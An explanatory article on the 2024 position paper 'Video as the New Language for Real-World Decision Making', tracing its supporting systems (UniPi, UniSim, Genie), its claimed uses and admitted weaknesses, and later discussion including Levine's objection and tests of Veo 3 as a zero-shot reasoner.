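# "Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making": the 2024 position paper by Sherry Yang, Dale Schuurmans and colleagues

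## The authors, the basic ideas and the research behind the paper, 2022 to early 2024

A video generation model is a machine-learning system that produces moving images, usually from a written description. In early 2024 people used such models mostly for entertainment. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argued in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* that the models could do more than this, and that video generation would do for the physical world what language modeling does for the digital one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from internet text and can then write, answer questions and plan. Yang and her co-authors expected models that learn from internet video to do comparable work in robotics, self-driving and science.

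The paper has eight authors. Jacob Walker, Jack Parker-Holder, Jake Bruce, Andre Barreto and Dale Schuurmans listed Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as their affiliation. Pieter Abbeel listed UC Berkeley, Yilun Du listed MIT, and Sherry Yang listed both Berkeley and Google DeepMind. They posted the preprint on 27 February 2024. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, published it that July with "Position:" added to the front of the title, which marks it as an argument for a view (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024).

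Yang, the first and corresponding author, was finishing a doctorate under Abbeel when the paper came out. Her website now lists her as an assistant professor at New York University and a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Schuurmans, the last author, is a research director at Google DeepMind and a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, according to his Google Research profile.

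### One formula, several jobs

Yang and colleagues represent a video as a sequence of frames, x = (x₀, …, xₜ), and treat a single image as a video with one frame. A video generation model is then a conditional probability, p(x|c), which describes how likely each video is given a condition c. Generating a clip means sampling from this distribution, so two clips generated with the same c can differ. For example, a request to put down a cup may produce a red cup one time and a blue one the next.

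What the model is good for depends on what goes into c.

| Condition c | What the model generates | Use in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A clip that fits the description | Films and animation |
| A first frame and text | A continuation of that scene in which the text comes true | Visual plans for robots |
| Another video and text | An altered version of the video | The same car journey in different weather |
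| A frame and an action | The frame that follows the action | Simulators |

Researchers distinguish planning from simulating. A policy is a rule or model that chooses an agent's next action from what it observes. A world model predicts what the environment will do next, often given an action. For example, a driver's habit of braking at a yellow light is a policy, and her sense of how far the car will slide on ice is a world model.

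Yang and colleagues trained one network that can act as both a world model and a policy. They used recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, with the frames and the players' actions in alternation. The network acts as a world model when the sequence so far ends in an action and it predicts the next frame, and as a policy when the sequence ends in a frame and it predicts the next action.

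### Three ways to generate a video

By 2024 nearly all language models shared one basic design, which predicts text one piece at a time, but video models had no standard design. Yang and colleagues called this "model heterogeneity" and listed it as an obstacle, along with poor data, hallucination and weak generalization.

Of the video models, autoregressive ones work most like language models. They split each frame into tokens, small units from a fixed vocabulary, and predict the tokens in order, basing each one on all those before it. Yang and colleagues considered them easier to train than diffusion models and noted that they handle long contexts well. Text and actions can also be represented as tokens, so one model can process all three. Generation is slow because the model predicts tokens one after another. Small errors also accumulate as the model builds on its own output, which makes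 long videos drift.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps, working on all the frames in parallel. They need no tokens, which can help image quality. But the repeated denoising is slow. In AIhub's *Interview with Sherry Yang* (2024), Yang said that simulating a few seconds of interaction could take up to a few minutes. She and her co-authors also saw no clear way to make diffusion models generate long sequences, and they warned that the models are sensitive to settings such as the noise schedule, which sets how much noise to add and remove at each step.

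Masked models are an intermediate approach. They start with all of a frame's tokens hidden and fill them in in batches. According to the position paper, Genie, a game-generating model from Google DeepMind, decodes a 920-token frame in 25 steps, compared with 920 steps if it decoded one token at a time. That averages about 37 tokens per step. At each step, the model predicts a token for every hidden position, keeps the most probable predictions and tries again on the rest. However, it samples the tokens within a step independently, so two tokens can each be plausible but not fit together.

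In practice, these families overlapped. The Minecraft model generates frames one after another, autoregressively, but fills in each frame by masking, in eight steps. Yang and colleagues thought better models would probably come from such combinations, along with faster generation and better long-term consistency.

### UniPi: a video as a plan

Much of the paper's evidence came from systems that its own authors had built in the previous thirteen months. The earliest, UniPi, addressed the difficulty of sharing data between robots. Robots differ in their joints and motors, so commands recorded on one are of little use on another. In *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed planning in pixels, which all robots with cameras have in common.

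UniPi works in two stages. First, a diffusion model takes the current camera image and a written instruction and generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. Then an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that turned one frame into the next, recovers the motor commands from each pair of consecutive frames. Only this second model needs recordings with action labels from the particular robot, so the video model can learn from footage of other machines or of people. In their April blog post *UniPi*, written for a wider audience, Yang and Du (2023) presented such agents as the natural next step after general-purpose models of language and images.

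UniPi did better in simulated tasks than the baselines that Du, Yang and colleagues compared it with. In their test on real-robot data, pretraining on internet video raised the success rate from 72.6% to 77.1%. This is limited evidence, because a classifier judged success by whether the generated videos showed a finished task, and no robot carried out the plans.

Speed was the more practical problem. In *Any-point Trajectory Modeling for Policy Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), including Abbeel, timed a version of UniPi at 8.14 seconds per plan. Their own method took 0.015 seconds because it predicts only the paths of selected points, rather than the whole picture. An eight-second delay is too long for a robot to replan at every step, so UniPi made one video at the start and executed it "open-loop", without looking again. It therefore could not adjust if a block slipped. A variant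 that did replan, with a smaller model and fewer frames, still needed 4.51 seconds each time.

### UniSim: a video as a consequence

Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced UniSim in October 2023, in *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators*. UniSim takes a few recent frames and an action and generates video of what would happen next, whereas UniPi generates video of what ought to happen. In the paper's notation, UniSim learns p(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where h is the recent history, a the action and o the next observation. The action can be an instruction ("open the drawer") or a low-level command that moves the robot's arm by a set distance. To simulate something longer, UniSim uses the last frames it generated as the new history and runs again.

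The main difficulty was the data, because internet images show many objects but no movement, while robot recordings show precise movement in only a few scenes. Yang, Du and colleagues converted everything to one format, with an action as the input and a video as the output. A captioned photograph became a one-frame video with its caption as the action. They cut successive views out of panoramic scans of buildings and added actions such as "turn left". The resulting diffusion model had 5.6 billion parameters and took 20 days to train on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

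To make the video obey the action, UniSim computes two noise estimates at each denoising step, one with the action and one without, and combines them as

(1 + η) × (estimate with the action) − η × (estimate without it).

A larger η exaggerates any difference the action makes. This standard technique, called classifier-free guidance, matters more here than in film-making because a simulator is useless if its controls have no effect.

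The experiment that bears most on decision making trained a policy inside UniSim. It went as follows:

1. Yang, Du and colleagues took a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters and trained it to copy human demonstrations of pushing blocks around a table.
2. They also trained it to estimate d, the number of steps left until a task is finished. A frozen copy supplied the reward: an action earned points in proportion to the fall in d.
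3. The policy then practiced in UniSim. It chose an action, UniSim generated the outcome, the frozen copy scored it, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring actions more likely.

Across 48 tasks, the success rate rose from 58% for plain copying to 81% after practice. On pointing tasks, which had few demonstrations, it rose from 12% to 71%. These are large gains, but people judged them by watching rollouts inside UniSim, the same simulator in which the policy had trained. A policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes could score well on such a test. Yang, Du and colleagues also showed the policy completing tasks on a real robot without further training, which partly addresses this concern, but they gave no real-world success rate to compare with the 81%.

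Another experiment used UniSim to make training data for longer tasks. A model trained on 10,000 simulated sequences reduced the distance between the blocks and their target positions by 34%, compared with 7% when the same model was trained on the original short recordings.

One further result supports the hope that video will follow the path of language, and another weakens it. Removing the broad internet data made the generated videos clearly worse, raising the Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of how far generated videos are from real ones, from 211 to 308. Making the model larger helped less than hoped. The distance fell from 278 to 225 as the model grew from 500 million to 1.6 billion parameters, but only to 211 at 5.6 billion. Yang, Du and colleagues called this flattening "slightly disappointing".

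UniSim also had a very short memory. It conditioned on four frames, and an apple in a closed drawer could be gone when the drawer opened again. In the interview with AIhub, Yang said that to remember a cup in a drawer for three days, the model would need three days of video as input. The work still won an outstanding paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations.

### Genie: actions without labels

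UniSim needed videos labelled with the actions they show, but most internet video lacks such labels. In 2022, Baker and colleagues developed one way to add them, Video PreTraining (VPT). They paid people to play Minecraft with their inputs recorded, trained an inverse dynamics model on those recordings, and used it to label a much larger body of video. In *Genie* (2024), Bruce, Dennis and colleagues tried to do without recorded inputs altogether. Bruce and Parker-Holder, two of the position paper's eight authors, worked on *Genie*, which came out on 23 February 2024, four days before the position paper's preprint.

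Genie learns latent actions, which are codes inferred from unlabeled video. During training, an encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change as one of eight codes. A decoder then has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Each code holds only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so it has to capture what the past frames cannot predict. In a platform game, that is mostly what the player did. After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded the encoder and let a human choose the code. Nobody can tell in advance what a given code does, but it does much the same thing from one scene to another, and the researchers compare using the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller.

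The full model had about 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games. It could generate a small playable world from a photograph or a child's sketch.

The most informative test for decision making used CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen in training. Bruce and colleagues used the latent action model to label videos of expert play with action codes, then trained a policy to predict those codes. They needed examples with real button presses only to match each code to a button. With as few as 200 of these examples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's true actions. CoinRun is a simple game, though. A smaller Genie model trained on robot videos also learned consistent codes for movements such as down, up and left, but Bruce and colleagues did not use it to control a robot.

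Genie's scaling results looked better than UniSim's. Its training loss fell steadily as its central component grew from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The two results do not contradict each other, because Genie was judged by training loss and UniSim by the realism of its finished videos. The first Genie was barely usable for interactive play. It ran at about one frame per second, and its memory held 16 frames, which is 1.6 seconds of footage at the speed of its training videos. Later versions were much faster and had much longer memories.

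### Sora

OpenAI publicly presented a similar idea on 15 February 2024, twelve days before the preprint, when it described Sora, a diffusion model that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video. Its *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called scaling such models a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. OpenAI also reasoned, much as the position paper did, that language models succeed partly because tokens put code, mathematics and many languages into one format, and it wanted small patches of video to serve the same purpose for visual data.

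OpenAI reported that objects in Sora's videos often persisted while hidden from view, and that a man could eat a burger and leave bite marks. It admitted that Sora got the physics of breaking glass wrong and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Its evidence consisted of sample videos, with no measurements of physical accuracy. OpenAI also did not describe any way to give Sora an action at each frame. When Sora generated Minecraft footage, it controlled the player as well as the world. In terms of p(x|c), the condition c was mainly text, or text with an image or video. A robot needs a model that accepts movements as input to compare the results of two possible movements. UniSim and Genie accepted such input, though their pictures were much poorer than Sora's.

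The preprint's reference list does not include Sora, which OpenAI had announced twelve days earlier. That left little time to revise the paper, but co-authors Bruce and Parker-Holder knew about Sora, since their Genie paper, released during those twelve days, cites OpenAI's report.

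## What the paper argued in February 2024, and the difficulties it admitted

Yang and colleagues began with language models and asked what had made them useful for so many tasks. They named three things:

1. Text is a unified representation, meaning one format that can hold many kinds of information.
2. Generating text is a unified task interface. Translation, summarizing and question answering used to be separate research problems, and now people pose all of them to one model as text to continue.
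3. Language models can interact with people, tools and other models, and feedback can improve their decisions, for example through reinforcement learning or search.

Yang, Schuurmans and their colleagues argued that video already holds information about how things look and move, and that many visual and physical tasks can be handled by asking a model to generate more frames. They argued that a video model could also simulate an environment in which an agent tries actions and learns from the results. They therefore expected video generation to become as useful in the physical world as text generation is in the digital one.

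They also thought that the first two properties have to match. A language model learns from text and answers in text, so it can apply broad knowledge to a specific task. The match is less complete for video. When a language model writes code, its output is the finished product, but a video of a robot folding a shirt still has to be turned into motor commands, as UniPi's inverse dynamics model does. A language model can also get feedback from real users and working tools. In much of the position paper, the video model takes the place of the environment, so the feedback is only as accurate as the model's predictions.

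### Why text is not enough, and why video

One reason to look beyond text is that its supply is limited. The position paper cites *Will we run out of data?* (2022), in which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much public text humans have written. In a later revision, they forecast that if trends continue, language models will train on datasets about as large as that stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. They also listed ways around the limit, including synthetic data and more efficient training. The shortage is therefore a reason to look for other data, but it does not show that video is the right choice.

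Yang and colleagues' other reason, which they considered perhaps more important, was that words cannot capture everything about the physical world. They gave the example of teaching someone to tie a knot using only words. They listed three kinds of information that text handles badly: how things look and where they are, how objects affect each other physically, and the precise movements in a task such as assembling furniture. A description of a car driving down the street usually leaves out the torque and friction on the wheels.

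Video does not fully solve that last problem, because a camera records the effects of forces but not the forces themselves. A full suitcase can look just like an empty one until somebody lifts it. Yang and colleagues wrote only that videos can "implicitly capture" such details.

Yang, Schuurmans and their colleagues preferred video to other formats partly because there is so much of it. They estimated that YouTube alone holds more than ten thousand years of footage. Video can also capture events at very different scales. For example, researchers have filmed atoms moving by ten-billionths of a meter, and light at a trillion frames per second. People can also watch a generated video to see what the model predicts, which the authors thought would help with debugging and thinking about safety. They did not test this idea, and it has limits because a video doesn't show the reasons for a model's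 prediction.

### One interface for many tasks

The clearest example of the task interface comes from computer vision. Suppose someone wants a depth map, an image whose shading shows how far each point is from the camera. The usual approach is to train a model for that purpose. With a general model that predicts frames, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a few photographs that already have depth maps.
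2. Arrange them like the frames of a video: photo, depth map, photo, depth map.
3. Add the new photo at the end and let the model generate the next frame.

The model receives pairs of images, each a photo and its depth map, followed by a new photo. If it has picked up the pattern, it generates the new photo's depth map as the next frame. Specifying a task through examples alone is called in-context learning. If the second image in each pair shows the outlines of objects instead, the same model should draw outlines.

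The position paper took this example from *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, by Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023). Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and learned from images alone. It turned each image into 256 tokens and could process 16 images at once. A typical prompt contained seven example pairs and a new image, which left room for one answer.

Bai and colleagues tested models of four sizes on estimating depth and three similar tasks. Larger models had lower perplexity on all four tasks, meaning they gave the correct answer a higher probability. In a test of locating landmarks on objects, the largest model placed 81.2% of the points correctly without training on that dataset, while the best of three specialized systems scored 78.6%. But the researchers said their model generally did not perform as well as specialized ones.

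This is good evidence that one model can do many vision tasks through one interface, but weaker evidence about video. Single still images made up 88.5% of the training data, which also included photos paired with their depth maps, so the model did not learn to estimate depth from internet footage alone. Prompts made of images can also be ambiguous. In one failure, the examples were about counting, but the model treated the task as a change of style and drew an apple in the shape of a pear.

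Yang and colleagues also borrowed examples of this model filling in the missing image in puzzles from a non-verbal IQ test, and called them "early signs of visual reasoning". Bai and colleagues had been more guarded. They wrote that one could imagine such an ability "with considerable squinting", and they gave no score.

#### Videos as answers

Yang and colleagues also argued that a video could answer a question. Someone who asked how to make an origami airplane could get a demonstration, perhaps one that starts from a picture of their own table. For longer tasks such as making sushi, a language model could break the work into steps and a video model could generate a clip for each. When the researchers generated how-to videos, some frames showed the right key moments, with hands doing intricate work. But they admitted that most of the videos were too short, simple or generic to answer the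 question fully.

#### Search as video

Breadth-first search is a standard method for finding the shortest route through a maze. It marks every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. Each stage can be drawn as a picture of the grid, and the pictures together form a short animation of the search. The position paper described learning to generate this animation as learning to search.

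Three of the position paper's authors had already run the experiment behind this claim. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), Yang, Abbeel and colleagues trained a network to predict each stage of the search from the previous one, and then to output the next move. It reached the goal every time in mazes it had not been trained on. A network trained to predict only the moves solved nearly all its training mazes but failed every time in large new ones.

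The result shows that learning the steps of a method can help a model handle new cases, but it provides little evidence about video generation models. The network was small, its "frames" were grids of labels rather than camera images, and its training data contained every stage of the search. A model trained on internet video would have to learn such a procedure without being shown every stage.

#### Pixels shared by different robots

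For robots, Yang and colleagues adopted UniPi's idea of planning in pixels. They noted that most researchers trained a separate video model for each robot, which wastes much of the benefit of a shared format. They therefore trained one model on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many kinds of robots. In her workshop slides from that year, *Foundation Models as Real-World Simulators*, Yang (2024) showed tasks such as pouring coins into a cup and opening an air fryer. The position paper describes the generated plans as highly realistic and successful, but this refers to what happens in the videos. Yang and colleagues did not report how often a robot could carry out the plans.

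### Four demonstrations of simulation

Yang and colleagues thought video simulators would be most useful where cameras can record plenty of footage but the rules of motion are hard to write down, as with clouds or soft objects. They generated examples in four areas and showed them all as sample frames, without success rates or measures of error.

Sample clips from the paper's Minecraft model show a player opening the inventory, breaking a stone block with a pickaxe and walking around. In one clip, a chest disappears after the player opens the inventory. Yang and colleagues recommended games as a testing ground because researchers can compare a generated game with the real one, but they gave no such comparison for Minecraft.

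UniSim had already simulated simple robot arm movements across a table. The new model accepted commands to move a robot's hand in any direction and rotate it. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues ran a policy on a real robot and then gave the same actions to the simulator, and the two videos generally agreed. But when they had the simulator repeat a single action many times, a bottle vanished. A policy that learns by trial and error will also try strange sequences of actions, and a simulator may be least reliable on those. They saw testing policies as the most immediate use, since tests on real robots can be dangerous.

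The model generated driving scenes with rain on the Golden Gate Bridge, dawn in Yosemite and snow on the road to Yosemite. Engineers often vary the scenery in a simulator so that a policy trained in it will cope with the real world. They normally program each variation by hand, but a video model could produce more natural ones from a text prompt. The authors did not train a driving policy on these scenes, so the examples do not show whether the variety helps.

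In one example, the model predicts how a silicon atom moves in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, when an electron microscope's beam hits it. The authors showed a starting image, the true next image and a generated image that closely resembles the true one. They described the model's fidelity as high.

The data came from Schwarzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Controlling Silicon Dopant Transitions in Graphene*, and their results show why a matching image is weak evidence of a good simulator. The atom moves at random, and even with the beam in the best position for five seconds, they estimated a 50% chance that it would jump to a neighboring site. A good simulator should therefore make the atom jump in about half of its attempts under those conditions, and checking this would take many generated images. Only 1,953 of the 6,754 recorded examples were usable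 after filtering.

Schwarzer and colleagues had steered a real silicon atom to chosen positions without generating any images. Other software first located the atoms. A small network then took the beam's position and duration and estimated the probability of each possible jump. When they used this network to choose the beam's position, the intended jump happened about half the time, compared with less than a quarter of the time at the other positions they tried. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that using their own simulator to choose the beam's settings would need further investigation.

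### The difficulties the authors listed

#### Missing footage and missing labels

Internet text covers most of the tasks people give language models. Internet video has much larger gaps, because people post what others will want to watch. A model of fluids might need hours of footage of moving water, which few people would upload. Videos of one particular robot arm folding clothes are also rare. Ten thousand years of YouTube footage may therefore contain very little about a given job, which weakens the argument from abundance. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues proposed that researchers collect and share specialized footage, as the contributors to Open X-Embodiment had done.

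Much of the existing footage lacks useful labels. One Minecraft dataset contains over 300,000 hours of play with speech transcripts, but no record of which buttons the players pressed. Robot recordings sometimes have no description, or only a vague one such as "interact with any object". Yang and colleagues suggested having other models write captions, inferring the actions as VPT does, or learning latent actions as Genie does. They left open whether latent actions would work in settings more complex than Genie's.

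#### Hallucination

All three families of video models produced inconsistent scenes. Besides the errors with the bottle and the chest, an orange disappeared after a hand put it in a drawer, and a cloud stopped abruptly at the edge of the original image. In another common error, a cup jumps into a robot's hand before the hand grasps it.

Yang and colleagues offered several possible explanations:

- Small objects count for little in training. Their diffusion model first generates frames of 24 by 40 pixels, or 960 in all. An object three pixels wide and three high fills less than 1% of such a frame, so the model pays only a small penalty for leaving it out.
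- If the training frames are too far apart in time, they can miss the moment when the hand closes around the cup.
- A model that predicts both an agent's behavior and its surroundings may confuse what the agent caused with what would have happened anyway.

These are plausible, but the authors did not test them. They proposed reinforcement learning with feedback from outside the model as a remedy, but did not test that either.

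Impossible instructions can also cause trouble. When Yang and colleagues showed the model a robot at a table and gave the instruction to wash hands, the generated view moved from the table to a kitchen sink. They considered this a fairly sensible response. But it would be a poor plan for a real robot bolted to a table in a room without a sink, so a planner also needs to recognize when it cannot follow an instruction.

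#### Weak generalization

Video models did poorly on images and requests unlike their training data, and the gaps in coverage make such cases common. Developers often train a model on small, blurry frames and use further models to sharpen the result, which helps prevent overfitting, or memorizing the training examples. The position paper's diffusion model started at 24 by 40 pixels and reached 192 by 320 in two steps. The authors guessed that sharp images contain fine detail that people cannot see and that makes it harder for the model to learn what matters. They offered no other remedy.

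### How strong the argument is

The analogy with language is a good reason to try video generation, but it does not prove that the approach will work, because two technologies can share three properties and still differ in a more important way. Language models also had a large body of test results by 2024, whereas most of the new evidence in the paper consists of example frames that the authors chose.

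Some of the paper's claims also have more support than others. The case for video models as planners and simulators rests partly on results already measured for UniPi and UniSim. The abstract's description of video models as "compute engines" has little support, mainly the maze experiment and an argument about computation. Some physical processes, such as showers of particles in a detector, take too much computation to calculate when many particles interact. The computation needed to generate a video of a shower depends on the video's resolution instead. This is only useful if the video is accurate, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

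In discussing Minecraft, Yang and colleagues also conceded that world models used for planning "perhaps do not have to be video models", which affects the paper's central claim. They wrote that researchers had often preferred latent state models, which compress what an agent sees into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change, without drawing the scene. A robot deciding how to pick up a cup, for example, needs to predict where the cup will be, but not the pattern on the wallpaper. Leaving out such detail can take much less computation, which matters because a planner may need to compare thousands of possible futures.

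Internet video could therefore be very valuable as training data even if the best planners never generate a frame. The paper's reasons for using video as a source of knowledge apply both to models that generate video and to those that don't. Its case for generating video depends more on people being able to inspect the output and on different tasks and robots being able to share one format. Yang, Schuurmans and their colleagues did not compare the two approaches in an experiment.

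In the ICML version, Yang and colleagues kept the preprint's abstract, including the phrase about compute engines. Yang presented the same analogy in her 2024 workshop slides, but she put more weight on evaluation in her list of next steps. Along with hallucination and real-world feedback, she listed the question of whether good world models lead to robots that succeed at their tasks.

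## How the paper was discussed, and whether video models can reason as language models do

The position paper drew little signed commentary, and most of the public discussion came from Yang herself. On 18 March 2024, three weeks after the preprint, she presented it on TWIML, a machine-learning podcast, in the episode *Video as a Universal Interface for AI Reasoning with Sherry Yang* (2024). The episode covered the analogy between video and language and the proposed uses of video models as planners, agents, compute engines and simulators.

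In her July interview with AIhub, Yang named evaluation as a practical problem, along with short memory and slow generation. People mostly judged by eye whether a generated video was realistic, which is too slow to do on a large scale. She suggested having a robot carry out the actions in a generated video and checking whether the real result looks the same. She also saw missing labels as an obstacle, a point also made in the position paper, because a text-to-video model needs clips paired with descriptions, and people had written many of those by hand. Slow generation worried her less, because other researchers were already speeding up diffusion models.

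Schuurmans gave video less attention in his talks. The abstract of his keynote at ICAPS (2024), a conference on automated planning, is mostly about language models, which he said are provably Turing complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. It mentions text-video models, as simulators for planning, only at the end. He gave much the same talk at Stanford that October, under the title *Computing and Planning with Large Generative Models* (2024). The abstract of his 2025 talk *Language Models and Computation* does not mention video. He does not offer a similar proof for video models in any of these abstracts, although the position paper had called both kinds of model compute engines.

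Yang's 2025 conference tutorial, *Scaling World Models for Agents*, focused on building simulated worlds in which agents can learn, and placed less emphasis on the analogy with language. She cited the position paper for the idea, which UniSim had already relied on, that any video with a matching "action" can be used to train a world model. Her closing slide warned that a world model could hijack any video people see on a computer, a safety concern that the position paper had not discussed.

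### Others who treated video as a language

Chen's (2025) doctoral thesis at MIT, *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, took a very similar position. Chen started from the failures of language models that can also process images. These models often misjudge distances, which robots need to judge accurately. Chen helped build a system that estimated distances better, but concluded that a model whose only output is language cannot express enough about sensing and moving. Chen therefore proposed video as the "foundational language" for robots, combined with planning, and described the resulting robot planner as preliminary.

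Chen's adviser, Vincent Sitzmann, said more bluntly in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that "language is the wrong language for embodied intelligence." But he also explained why researchers cannot simply copy the approach used for language models. If a model just predicts the next pixels as a language model predicts words, its pictures soon turn into something like noise. His group's method, Diffusion Forcing, combines step-by-step prediction with diffusion so that the model can keep generating frames without this degradation. Yang and her co-authors had expected this kind of combination to work best, and Yang's 2025 slides listed it among the designs that could scale.

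### Levine's objection

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley and the company Physical Intelligence, raised a more basic problem in his June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, which discusses why models that predict the next frame of a video had learned so much less than models that predict the next word. In passages that latentnumber (2025) posted on a discussion forum, Levine suggested that language models may not learn about the world the way people do. People wrote the text, so it already contains the results of human perception and thought, and a language model can copy some of those results without learning how people reached them. A video model can't do this and has to learn for itself what the objects are, which of them matter and what causes what.

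The sentence "I moved the glass so the baby couldn't reach it" mentions two of the many things in a room, the glass and the baby, and gives a cause and a purpose. A video of the same moment also shows the curtains and the pattern on the rug, and nothing in the pixels marks the glass and the baby as important.

Levine developed this second point in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a camera pointing out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could use all its capacity to predict the clouds and never learn to predict the people. He said text, by contrast, has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about". He also noted that the idea of building intelligence by predicting video is older than the idea of using text, but text led to useful systems first.

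Levine's argument is a serious problem for the position paper's analogy. If he is right, language models owe much of their success to the content of text, and the same training may work much less well on video. But his argument only explains why video models have lagged so far, and they could still catch up with more data, larger networks or better training.

Levine still thought robots could learn from video, and that they would learn more if they had a job to do, because the job determines what is worth noticing. He gave the example of someone who watches sports recordings for a year and only then finds out that they have to play tennis. They would have learned much more if they had known from the start. He did not think purpose alone would solve the problem, but he said that web data already helped robots cope with new situations.

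He was also cautious about practicing in a learned simulator. In his view, an agent can use imagined experience to rehearse and compare possible actions, but new information about the world still has to come from outside. The position paper's proposal partly fits this view, because internet video is an outside source. His view also implies that a robot cannot learn facts from a video model if they appear in neither the footage nor the robot's own experience.

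Other researchers drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same allegory, in which prisoners see only shadows on the wall of a cave. According to The Decoder, a team from Meta and New York University called text a lossy compression of reality and compared language models to people who describe the shadows without having seen the objects. The team took this as a reason to train models on images and video as well. Both views can be true, since text may leave out much of the world and still be easier for models to learn reasoning from.

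### What Veo 3 could do without special training

In the interview, Levine said that video generation had not yet produced systems that people could ask to do anything beyond making more images and videos. That same month, Wiedemer, Li and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published the strongest evidence so far that this was changing. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), they tested Veo 3, Google's video generation model. They cited the position paper when arguing that video models, like language models, are now large networks that learn to continue material from the web.

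Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and had it generate eight seconds of video starting from that picture. They analyzed 18,384 videos in total. The tests were "zero-shot", meaning that they gave the model no further training and no worked examples. The vision model by Bai and colleagues, by contrast, had needed several pairs of example images in each prompt.

For 62 of the tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues made twelve videos each and judged for themselves how many succeeded. The tasks ranged from sharpening a blurred photo to showing how to roll a burrito. Veo 3 also completed some searches of the kind the position paper had described as video, including a breadth-first search through a tree. The researchers called this step-by-step solving of a visual problem "chain-of-frames", after chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps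 before it answers.

The researchers who tested Veo 3 treated any success rate above zero as a sign that it had the ability, so one successful video out of twelve was enough for a task to count. They also claimed only that nobody had explicitly trained Veo 3 for these tasks. Its training data may still have included some of the many animated puzzles and drawing lessons on the web.

The researchers measured seven other tasks more carefully. The table gives results for four of them, counting the best of ten tries.

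| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (1 is a perfect score) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist model |
| Outlining objects (1 is a perfect overlap) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up the right number of animals | up to 93% | Veo 2 was near chance |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Veo 3 did somewhat better at finding edges than its score suggests, because it lost points for tracing leaves and tire patterns that the people who made the answer key had skipped. The object-outlining test was fairly easy, with one to three large objects in each picture.

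The improvement over Veo 2 is striking, because Google announced the two models only about five months apart. But success within ten tries is a lenient test, since a model that solved a maze on one try in seven would solve it at least once in ten tries about 79% of the time. Such success is useful if something can check the answers, as a simple program can with a maze, but less useful to a robot that has to choose one plan and act on it. Wiedemer and colleagues saw the gap between one try and ten as room for improvement, since methods that generate several answers and pick the best have also helped language models.

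Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's language model at the time, beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text but did worse than Veo 3 on 9×9 mazes. It generally did poorly when given mazes as pictures. The image editor Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. Generating a series of frames therefore seems to help with some spatial problems, though a single edited image is sometimes enough.

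Veo 3 was much weaker on visual analogies, where it saw one object change and had to change another in the same way. It could often copy a change of color or size, but it scored below the 33% expected from guessing on reflections and rotations, so its errors were systematic. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or get a sofa through a small door, which are closer to what a household robot would need to do.

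#### Who solved the puzzle?

In Google's service, a language model rewrites each instruction before the video model receives it. This complicates the results, because the language model might solve the puzzle and put the answer in the new instruction. Wiedemer and colleagues thought this had probably happened with Sudoku. For most purposes, they treated the two models as one system.

To check the video model's own contribution, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures for three key tasks: mazes, completing a symmetrical pattern and steering a robot through a scene. It could not solve them reliably, so a language model is unlikely to have solved those three on its own, but they are only a few of the tasks in the study. The rewriter could also have helped without solving the task, for example by describing the picture more clearly. Running the video model without the rewriter would have been a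 more direct test.

Even a perfect control would not fully answer Levine's argument. Veo 3 follows written instructions, and as Yang had told AIhub, a model learns to do that from videos with descriptions. Those descriptions contain some of the human abstraction that Levine thought made text so valuable. The study is good evidence that a video model can be a general tool for vision, but weaker evidence that training on video alone is enough to produce one.

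### Where Veo 3 broke down

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on harder problems and reached a less favorable verdict. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* introduced MME-CoF, a set of tests in twelve categories, including geometry, physics, counting, medical images and tasks for robots. Five experts chose the cases, mostly from existing tests, and wrote the instructions. The researchers generated six videos for each case and graded the results as good, moderate or bad.

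Veo 3 could follow a short route with few turns, though not every time. On long routes with many branches, it took wrong turns and jumped from place to place. In one case it drifted toward an eye-catching square in the middle of the grid instead of following the required steps. When asked to move a printer, it often failed to find the printer and sometimes made one appear. It located large, distinct objects well but missed small ones in cluttered scenes. When it folded flat shapes into solid ones, the sides often failed to line up or passed through each other.

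Guo, Chen and colleagues concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but might work well alongside models built for reasoning. They also tested Sora 2, Kling and Seedance, and found that most of the models had limited reasoning ability across the tasks. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video*.

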